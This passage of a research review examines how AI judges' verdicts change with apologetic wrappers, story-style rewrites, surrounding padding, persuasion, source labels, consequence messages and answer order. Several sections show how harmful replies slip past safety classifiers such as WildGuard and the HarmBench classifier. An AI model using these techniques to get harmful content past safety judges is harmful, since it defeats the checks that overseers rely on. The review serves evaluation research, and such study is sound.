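The general rubric already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone, and a specific warning about refusals followed by harmful detail. The better, content-only rubric was shorter, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to check only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. Because the rubrics differ in length, wording and definition of harm, the experiment doesn't show which difference helped. The content-only rubric also wasn't better in every case. Adding a lecture to refusals flipped 2.3% of correct verdicts under the content-only rubric, compared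 with 0.4% under the general one, although both percentages represent only a handful of replies.

A safety benchmark that relies on a vulnerable judge could favour chatbots that habitually apologise before complying. Zhou and colleagues checked whether wrappers changed the ranking of the four chatbots that wrote the replies, but couldn't confirm any change because the ranking was unstable even without wrappers. For six of the seven language-model judges, the chatbot ranked safest kept its place in only 39–85% of bootstrap samples.

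### Rewriting the whole reply

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the harmful text itself changes style, which wrappers can't show. A language model rewrote 100 replies, half harmful and half safe, as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

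The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that four open safety judges missed. The last column comes from a separate test, which placed harmless answers before and after the original reply.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story | Between harmless answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2 13B) | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
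| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the HarmBench classifier showed a large change, missing 6 of the originals and 18 of the story versions. The story style also reduced false alarms for every judge except Llama Guard 3. It seems to have made the other three more likely to label replies "safe" in general, rather than causing more errors on both harmful and safe replies.

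WildGuard had the best accuracy on the original replies, but it labelled every reply safe once harmless answers surrounded it. That change did not affect the HarmBench classifier, but when Eiras and colleagues appended increasingly long harmless text, the share of harmful replies it missed rose from 12% to 94%. Accuracy on ordinary replies is evidently a poor predictor of these failures.

### Apologies in side-by-side comparisons

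The judges discussed so far labelled one reply at a time. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, or whether they were tied. The judges came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, and all are now several generations old.

One test paired each reply with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, so the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points (the share of comparisons that copy won minus the share it lost), and GPT-4o favoured it by 83 points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, while the larger Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

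A second test, closer to how people use judges, compared replies from two different chatbots, with the apology added to all of one chatbot's replies. This raised that chatbot's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 13 with GPT-4o, but by only 1 point with Mistral Large and Command R Plus. With Command R, it lowered the win rate by 8 points. Repeating the comparisons unchanged moved win rates by at most 0.6 points, so noise can't explain the larger shifts.

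The gap between 97 and 15 points shows how much test design matters. When two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. Real pairs also differ in other ways that usually outweigh the apology. Although the first test is good at detecting a preference, the second better indicates its practical effect.

Other additions had much smaller effects in the second test. A friendly offer of further help and a longer rewrite with the same meaning each changed win rates by at most about 2 points. A fake source never raised win rates noticeably and lowered them by up to 8 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a panel of three judges with partly opposite biases, which reduced the shifts but did not eliminate the preference for apologies.

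### Polish, padding and emotional tone

Longer text did have a large effect in a different task. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, maths and other subjects. One answer in each pair was correct, and the other contained a planted error. GPT-4o then wrote two new versions of each pair: a polished one that was more formal but similar in length, and a padded one in which only the flawed answer became about twice as long.

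| Judge | Verdicts changed by polishing | Verdicts changed by padding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 41.4% |

These figures cover all verdicts, not only the initially correct ones, and Li and colleagues don't report a noise floor to subtract. The two columns also can't show whether polish or length has the larger effect, because both answers were polished, which gives neither an advantage, but only the flawed one was padded. One-sided formatting can have a large effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose a version with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

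Some of the padding effect may be legitimate. The judges had to choose the more "accurate, complete, and reliable" answer, so a longer answer might earn credit for completeness. The padding was supposed to repeat existing points, but the automatic check covered only its length. The annotators in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* often disagreed about whether a lengthened sentence still made the same claim. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same padded answers and changed few verdicts, so the padded answers alone can't explain the 41.4%.

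Li and colleagues also polished and padded 350 pairs from JudgeBench. They released the individual verdicts but did not report results for these variants, so the table covers only their own question set.

Emotional tone can matter more than polish. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose. Rewriting the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Part of this drop could be a reasonable reaction to the rubric, which included helpfulness as well as accuracy, but an angry tone doesn't make a correct explanation of a sum wrong.

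Lukassen and colleagues gave the same tests to newer language-model judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These judges were less biased than the typed decision models, after subtracting the changes that occur on identical input. But the same prompts tended to cause trouble for both kinds, so the newer judges probably still have some of the same weaknesses.

### Faithful rewrites with opposite results

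Paraphrasing can shift scores even when it gives no answer an advantage over a rival. *Judging a Review by its Cover* used GPT-5-mini to score 674 human-written peer reviews and 4,044 faithful rewrites of them. It applied 29 metrics, each with a rubric for some aspect of a review's quality. When annotators checked 50 of the rewrites, they rated the feedback as equivalent to the original in 94% of their judgments.

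Rewriting the reviews changed average scores significantly on 23 of the 29 metrics. The rewrites gained 0.38 points for comprehensiveness on a 5-point scale, but lost 1.19 points for analytical depth on a 10-point scale that compared them with a human-written review. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same overall classification on 24 of the 29 metrics.

Only seven metrics met the study's standard for robustness, and most of those measured fairly concrete things, such as the number of useful insights. The standard is rather strict for a judge with steady scores, because it requires evidence that the average shift is smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes. A metric whose score changes vary little can therefore fail because of a tiny shift. One metric, about whether a review gives examples, failed after moving by just 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis also treats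 about six rewrites of each review as independent evidence, which makes the p-values too small. For metrics such as constructiveness, kinder wording may deserve a higher score.

Paraphrasing had almost no effect on accuracy in a more concrete task. In Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges read logs of AI agents and identified the step where something went wrong. Paraphrasing the reasoning at the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A reviewer found 56 of 60 sampled rewrites equivalent and the other four slightly different. The accuracy results suggest that rewording did not systematically help or hurt the judges, though some individual verdicts may have flipped and cancelled out.

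### Persuading a maths grader

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive language affects how judges score mathematics, where it should matter little. The researchers collected up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. They then added persuasive sentences and asked 14 judges to score each solution from 0 to 5. The seven persuasion techniques included flattery, pity, claims of expert approval and references to the judge's supposed earlier decisions.

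The largest average increase among the four judges with detailed results was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. References to earlier decisions were the most effective technique overall, with an average increase of 3.55%, or roughly a tenth of a point, in the cases where they raised the score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary leniency was a bigger problem, since it gave the faulty solutions on another benchmark an average of 4.40 before any persuasion.

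Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are mixed. The average score it gave rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Saying that most people agreed with a solution lowered the average score on every benchmark, by 2.6% to 6.5%. The researchers count any increase as a successful attack, but random changes alone would produce an increase about half the time. The strongest evidence that GPT-4o is vulnerable comes from the appeal to reciprocity, which emphasised the writer's effort and raised scores on five of the six benchmarks.

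Persuasion also had some effect when Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions. References to its earlier decisions raised one side's share of wins from 36% to 42%, while the other side's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Almost all the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. Combining two techniques raised Qwen's individual scores by as much as 10.6% on one benchmark. Telling it to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse.

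### Why do some judges move more than others?

Larger and more accurate judges are not reliably safer. WildGuard was accurate but easily misled by surrounding text, and GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference for apologies. Most judges are also vulnerable to some kinds of change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 types of bias and found severe bias in most of its judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's susceptibility score ranged from 1.7 to 22.1, depending on the type. An average over judges or over types of change can therefore mislead anyone choosing a judge for a specific job.

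The usual explanation is that judges learn to associate a style with quality or safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so in ordinary data an apology is a fairly good sign of a safe reply. A judge that relies on this sign will do well on such data but can misjudge a harmful answer that begins with an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant offer this explanation for their results, but they didn't test it by examining or altering the judges' training data.

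Xu and Gao tested a shortcut of this kind. In 310 of their 311 agent logs, the written reasoning stopped immediately after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors, so a judge could find the error by looking for the last step with reasoning. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on these logs, and both were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

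They then added plausible reasoning after the error without correcting it. The trained judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while the judges without this training lost at most 9. Before training, the larger Qwen model lost only 4.5 points from the same change. This is good evidence that training data can teach a judge to depend on presentation, but it doesn't show that the preference for apologies arose the same way.

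Another possible explanation is that judges prefer text that resembles what they would have written. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, on judges that preferred English answers to answers in other languages. Less surprising answers tended to win, but the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude. The preference for English remained among comparisons with the same difference in perplexity, especially against less common languages such as Yoruba, so familiarity is at most part of the explanation.

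A judge is also easier to sway when it has little other basis for its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues checked this in the typed decision models' probabilities and found that most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure about. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The judges that were best at spotting invented facts also tended to resist padding, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though with only seven judges this is suggestive at best. If a judge can't see the error in an answer, length may be enough to decide the verdict.

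## Does changing the judge's instructions or context change the verdict?

Some verdicts change when only the judge's instructions or context change. This happens most on graded scales and with borderline texts, where a small change is enough to alter the verdict.

### The same question in other words

*JudgeSense* measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when its instructions are reworded. Its Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict under two wordings. Suppose a judge rates the coherence of five summaries from 1 to 5 with one wording, then a second, then the first again. The JSS is the share of summaries rated the same in the first two runs, and comparing the first and third runs shows how often ratings change even when the wording doesn't.

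| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First wording | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Second wording | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| First wording again | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The two wordings give the same score for summaries 1, 3 and 4, so the JSS is 3/5 = 0.6. But the score for summary 5 also changed when the first wording was used again, so repeat agreement with an unchanged prompt is only 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting this from the JSS gives −0.2, so rewording lowered agreement by 20 percentage points and noise accounts for the other 20 points of disagreement.

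The current version covers 880 items and 25 judges from eight developers, though none from OpenAI. The table includes only judges that repeated their verdicts at least 90% of the time on the task.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coherence of a summary | 1–5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of an answer | Yes/no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Preference between two answers | A/B | 20 | 4.5 points |
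| Relevance of two passages | A/B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Most of the extra loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. If 4 and 5 count as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss falls to 7.4 points. The study treats a loss above 2 points as practically important. If related models from one developer aren't counted as independent, the evidence doesn't establish a loss above that threshold for preference or relevance.

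The judges differ widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since larger Qwen 3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

This measure can understate how much wording affects a noisy judge. Suppose a judge says "yes" to an item 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. Two verdicts from different wordings agree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two from the same wording agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The measured loss is 16 points, although the wording changed the chance of a "yes" by 40 points. Something similar happened when the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly. Its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss shrank from 20.6 to 12.4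 points.

Nobody independently checked the forty pairs of wordings in the current version, so part of the lost agreement may reflect small differences in meaning.

### Voting across five wordings

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They combined 12 datasets with six families of judging task, such as dialogue quality and factual correctness, to get 33 set-ups. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL) judged each set-up with five prompt wordings, making 825 conditions.

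They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in their breakdown by task, ranging from 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from its evidence to 0.26 for judging overall dialogue quality. Ten human annotators given the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

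These figures don't translate directly into flip rates, because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if most verdicts are the same. For example, if a judge says "yes" to 90% of replies under each of two wordings, chance alone produces 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of about 0.11.

The wordings may also differ in meaning. With one, the judge decides whether a reply is "understandable", and with another, whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds like a higher standard. Annotators rated how far the paired wordings set the judge the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100, so some of the changed verdicts may be justified.

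Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes changed which chatbot came first. When the judges scored four chatbots on factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, but none changed on one set of everyday dialogues. No wording was clearly the best. On three datasets with human ratings, the default wording's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's.

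Subasic and colleagues then combined the five verdicts in several ways and compared the results with the human ratings. The table shows the correlations.

| Dataset | Most common verdict | Average | Only items where more than half agree | Same, with the average for the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UPHELD | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

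The third method looks best, but it gives no verdict when the wordings disagree too much. On graded tasks, more than half of the wordings agreed for only 58.7% of items, and these are probably the easier ones. The method in the last column gives every item a verdict, but it does worse than a plain average on two of the three datasets. Disagreement between wordings seems more useful for finding doubtful items than for improving the verdicts on them.

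Judging an item under five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus. They estimate that this cuts the average from 5 calls per item to 1.99 and recovers 86% of the decisions. But their calculation applies the classifier's success rate on stable items (69%) to all items. On graded tasks, the first verdict matched the consensus only 44% of the time. Given that share, the classifier's published error rates imply about three calls per item, a reduction of 40% instead of 60%.

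The researchers also did not test asking the same wording five times for comparison, and they acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from repetition alone.

### When the question is reversed

An early version of *JudgeSense* treated a reversed question as a paraphrase, which made its judges look seriously unstable on factuality. One of the five wordings asked whether a response contained errors, so a judge should answer "no" to that wording and "yes" to the other four when the response is accurate. The scoring program counted these correct answers as a disagreement, and all nine judges scored about 0.63.

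Five wordings make ten pairs, and four of those include the reversed question. If all ten pairs are equally common, a perfectly consistent judge scores only 0.60. The judges scored almost exactly that before the researchers removed six pairs that had failed an equivalence check. All nine models got nearly the same score, which was another sign that the test was at fault. The researchers have since withdrawn the data behind these figures and removed the reversed wording.

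Negating a question should reverse the correct answer, so it is a different test from paraphrasing, which should leave the answer unchanged. Testers can still use negated questions to check whether a judge's answers are logically consistent, provided they account for the reversal when comparing them. A failure is harder to interpret, because a judge that misreads the negation may still be stable under ordinary rewording.

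In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same question, for example whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. The table shows how often selected judges gave incompatible answers.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
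| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% |

Random guessing would give 50%, and a judge that always said "no" would give 100%. Qwen 2.5 3B averages above 50% because it said "no" too often under either wording of the question. The larger judges had much weaker leanings. The Llama models leaned towards "yes" by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the OpenAI models towards "no" by at most 1.4. The rates in the table include ordinary noise, so the effect of the negation itself may be smaller.

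The choice of opposites also matters. Every reply is either "toxic" or "non-toxic", but a reply can be neither "fine" nor "problematic", so a judge could answer "no" to both without contradiction.

### Labels about the author and date

A judge may also respond to information about a text's source. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each pair twice, with the source labels swapped the second time but the texts and their order unchanged.

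GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when those labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Author labels also had some effect on verdicts. Labeling a story human-written instead of machine-written raised its chance of winning by 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini. When GPT-4o judged answers, "expert" beat "unknown source" by 18 points. Marioriyad and colleagues infer a full ranking of expert, human, language model and unknown, from most to least favored, but several of the steps rest on shifts of only 3 to 7 pairs in 100.

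A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since a medical explanation from 1950 may be outdated. If the judge had relied on the date for that reason, it could have said so in its explanation. None of the explanations, from either judge on either dataset, mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

The output format may be partly responsible, because the judge had to give its choice before a brief reason. A language model writes in order, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the choice. Either way, swapping the labels revealed a bias that reading the explanations would not have.

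### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a stricter procedure makes judges less dependent on labels. Most of their comparisons used two paraphrases of the same summary, so the correct verdict was a tie. One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to an older summarisation program. The researchers varied the labels in five ways:

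- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the labels assigned as correct.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge with no useful information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels first, then the correct ones after the judge has given a verdict.

In the Proof-Before-Preference procedure, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit these notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the totals determine the ranking.

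The table compares this with asking for a verdict directly and with telling the judge to consider the four criteria. The ranges cover five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr.

| Result | Direct verdict | Four criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ties recognised without labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed in Reveal-After | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
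| Shift towards a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Listing criteria helped judges recognise ties but made them more vulnerable to padding. Proof-Before-Preference did best on all three measures, but a judge that declared every comparison a tie would have done even better. The procedure therefore needs testing on pairs where one summary is clearly worse. The results have no confidence intervals.

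The evidence about the labels themselves is less clear. With correct labels, every judge that gave direct verdicts moved towards the favoured summary. If the labels' meaning caused this, swapping them should have pulled verdicts the other way, but it had almost no such effect. A placebo badge, however, moved three of the five judges. Tapwal and colleagues report these results mainly as the share of all movement that went in the label's direction, which can be 100% even if very few verdicts changed.

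### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model that wrote the replies. One added message warned that low scores would lead to retraining, another warned that low scores would lead to permanent removal, and a third said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. Three judges labelled the same 1,520 replies under each message and with no message, giving 18,240 verdicts.

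The largest effects were on borderline replies, which presented harmful or misleading material as ordinary information. The table shows how many of the 150 borderline replies based on HarmBench each judge labelled unsafe.

| Judge | No message | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
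| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The average effect across all replies from the two safety benchmarks was smaller, between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points depending on the judge. The published tables split these results into 72 comparisons, of which 46 moved towards "safe", 16 moved towards "unsafe" and 10 didn't move. None of the messages made Qwen more lenient on borderline replies from WildGuard, the other benchmark.

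Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then affect more people. They suggest that judges become lenient whenever the stakes seem high. But all the messages concerned consequences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of adding any paragraph marked as important. The prompt also didn't define "unsafe", so the judges had little guidance in borderline cases.

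DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the order of the output can't explain an omission. A keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences. That is suspicious, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in any discussion of harmful text. The search may have failed, or the reasoning it covered may have been very short, so the result is weaker evidence of a hidden influence than it first appears.

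### Objecting after the verdict

The context can also change after the judge has answered. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose one answer from each of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for the rejected answer by expressing doubt, offering reasons or saying that outside experts disagreed.

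These objections reversed 49% of verdicts overall, and the appeal to experts reversed 74%. The judges had reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every verdict, so their confidence was not a useful warning of reversal.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. The reversal rate fell to 19.4% overall and 31.7% for the appeal to experts, which makes sense because about half of the messages now supported the original choice. But the judges didn't move towards the recommended answer on balance. The published figures imply that they reversed about 21% of verdicts when the message supported their choice and 18% when it opposed it. So here the judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge recommended. That is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first experiment, where every message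 opposed the verdict.

Reconsidering a verdict can correct a mistake as well as cause one. In the first experiment, objections reversed 54% of the verdicts that didn't match human preferences and 45% of those that did. Because 68% of the original verdicts matched, most reversals (64%) replaced a verdict that matched human preferences with one that didn't. After the appeal to experts, the share of verdicts that matched fell from 67% to 48%.

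Objections reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% on other pairs. Both judges are old, but *Jagged Judges* found the same pattern in frontier models.

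## Does the order of presentation change the verdict?

The order of presentation can change a verdict, most often when the judge has to choose between answers of similar quality. The strength of the evidence depends on what changes places:

- **Two answers in a pair:** many studies have measured this, with old and fairly recent judges.
- **Several answers in a list:** there is less evidence, but one recent study tested a remedy on two strong models.
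- **Criteria or score options in a rubric:** controlled tests exist, mostly on open models.
- **Facts within one text:** this is the least well measured, and much of the evidence comes from models that answer questions or make diagnoses instead of judging.

Reordering facts can also change the content. "She took the drug and her fever fell" describes different events from "her fever fell and she took the drug", and a proof may fail if it uses a result before establishing it. A tester should therefore shuffle only facts that don't depend on each other, such as the number of deaths in the treated and untreated groups of a trial.

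### Position bias and the swap test

Position bias, which Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. According to the literature review in *JudgeSense*, another 2023 paper, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found that GPT-4 favoured the first answer. A later study of 12 judges and more than 100,000 comparisons found that the bias was a stable property of each judge and varied with the difference in quality between the answers.

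The usual way to detect an order effect is a swap test, in which the judge compares answers X and Y twice, once in each order. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, with no ties allowed.

| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| X | X | Prefers X in both orders | 45 |
| Y | Y | Prefers Y in both orders | 25 |
| X | Y | Always picks the first position | 24 |
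| Y | X | Always picks the second position | 6 |

The preferred answer changes in 24 + 6 = 30 pairs. With X first, X wins 45 + 24 = 69% of the comparisons, but with Y first it wins 45 + 6 = 51%. The net preference for the first position is 24 − 6 = 18 percentage points.

Order can affect verdicts even when the net preference is small. If the last two rows each had 15 pairs, the net preference would be zero, but the judge would still change its choice in 30% of pairs.

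### Why do recent studies disagree?

*Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias. Five judges compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and the net preference for either position was at most 4 percentage points. But in the early version of *JudgeSense*, eight of nine judges chose answer A in every comparison.

The main reason for this is that the correct answer was always A in the early version of *JudgeSense*, so a perfect judge would also have chosen A every time. The choice of models can't explain it, because both studies tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The current version of *JudgeSense* shows every pair in both orders, and its judges choose A at a median rate of 50.4% for preference and 51.8% for relevance. It includes no OpenAI judges, so GPT-4o's result has not been retested directly.

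The 0.04 figure is limited because the judges in *Judging the Judges* could declare a tie, an easy decision when two answers are identical. The same judges were less stable on 400 pairs of real chatbot answers. When the study counted any disagreement between the two orders as a tie, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. GPT-4o's share rose 17 points, from 4% to 21%, so roughly 17% of its verdicts must have changed after the swap, though some of the changes may be ordinary noise.

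Order has a larger effect when judges must choose between similar texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Each summary was about a tenth as long as its article, so length gave neither side much of an advantage. The table shows how often, out of 1,200 pairs, each judge picked the same position in both orders.

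| Judge | Article before summaries: always first | Article before summaries: always second | Article after summaries: always first | Article after summaries: always second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Noise alone should produce about as many "always first" as "always second" results, so it can't explain DeepSeek-V3.1's split of 52.3% to 1.0%. The prompt's layout strongly influenced the direction of the preference. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the end, GPT-OSS-120B had a net preference of only 1 point, but it still changed its choice in almost 24% of pairs.

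The labels on the answers can also matter. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or wording could move this preference by 5 to 10 points. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias made them favour the second answer even more.

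Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. That fits the earlier finding about quality gaps, but they didn't vary the gap themselves. In their set, the pairs on which judges changed their choice were hardly more similar in wording than the others, so similar wording doesn't identify the difficult cases.

Allowing ties doesn't reliably make verdicts on real answers more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. With the article placed first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but in another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. With the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning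 ties seems to have changed how it chose.

The two studies therefore conflict mostly because of their test items. The answer key in the early version of *JudgeSense* made judges look biased, and *Judging the Judges* measured bias on pairs that were obvious ties.

### What is lost by calling disagreement a tie?

Many evaluations run both orders and record a tie whenever the verdicts differ. This removes the advantage of a favoured position, because a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. In the invented example, X gets 45 wins, Y gets 25, and the other 30 pairs are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, X's score is 60%, midway between its scores of 69% and 51% in the two orders.

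But those 30 ties now look the same as pairs the judge rates as equal. X may be better in most of them, and the judge may even have chosen it on merit in one of the two orders.

In *Judging the Judges*, the tie rule lowered accuracy for all five judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is better by design and a tie is never correct. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 11.1 for GPT-4o, the largest drop. On the 400 chatbot pairs, where people had called 24% of comparisons ties, the same rule raised agreement with the human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Whether the rule helps therefore depends partly on how many real ties the data contain.

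A judge can also become more consistent by choosing a winner less often. Zarei and colleagues asked their judges to assess four criteria separately, write an analysis of each summary first, and use the "equal" option where appropriate. Disagreement between orders was 44–65% lower than when the judges assessed the criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option. But they picked the same winner in both orders only 9–29% of the time, and called the summaries equal in both orders 51–67% of the time. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell how many of these ties were justified.

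Preferences that stay the same when the order is swapped are mostly consistent with one another. In the original forced-choice test, Zarei and colleagues looked for sets of three summaries in which every comparison had a stable winner. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, in the worst case, only 117 of 800 sets had a stable winner in all three comparisons.

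Statistical models can correct for position without discarding the disagreements. *DIAL* (2026) takes this approach to combine several judges with a limited number of human comparisons. A simple model of this kind assumes that

- log-odds that X wins when shown first = d + b
- log-odds that X wins when shown second = d − b,

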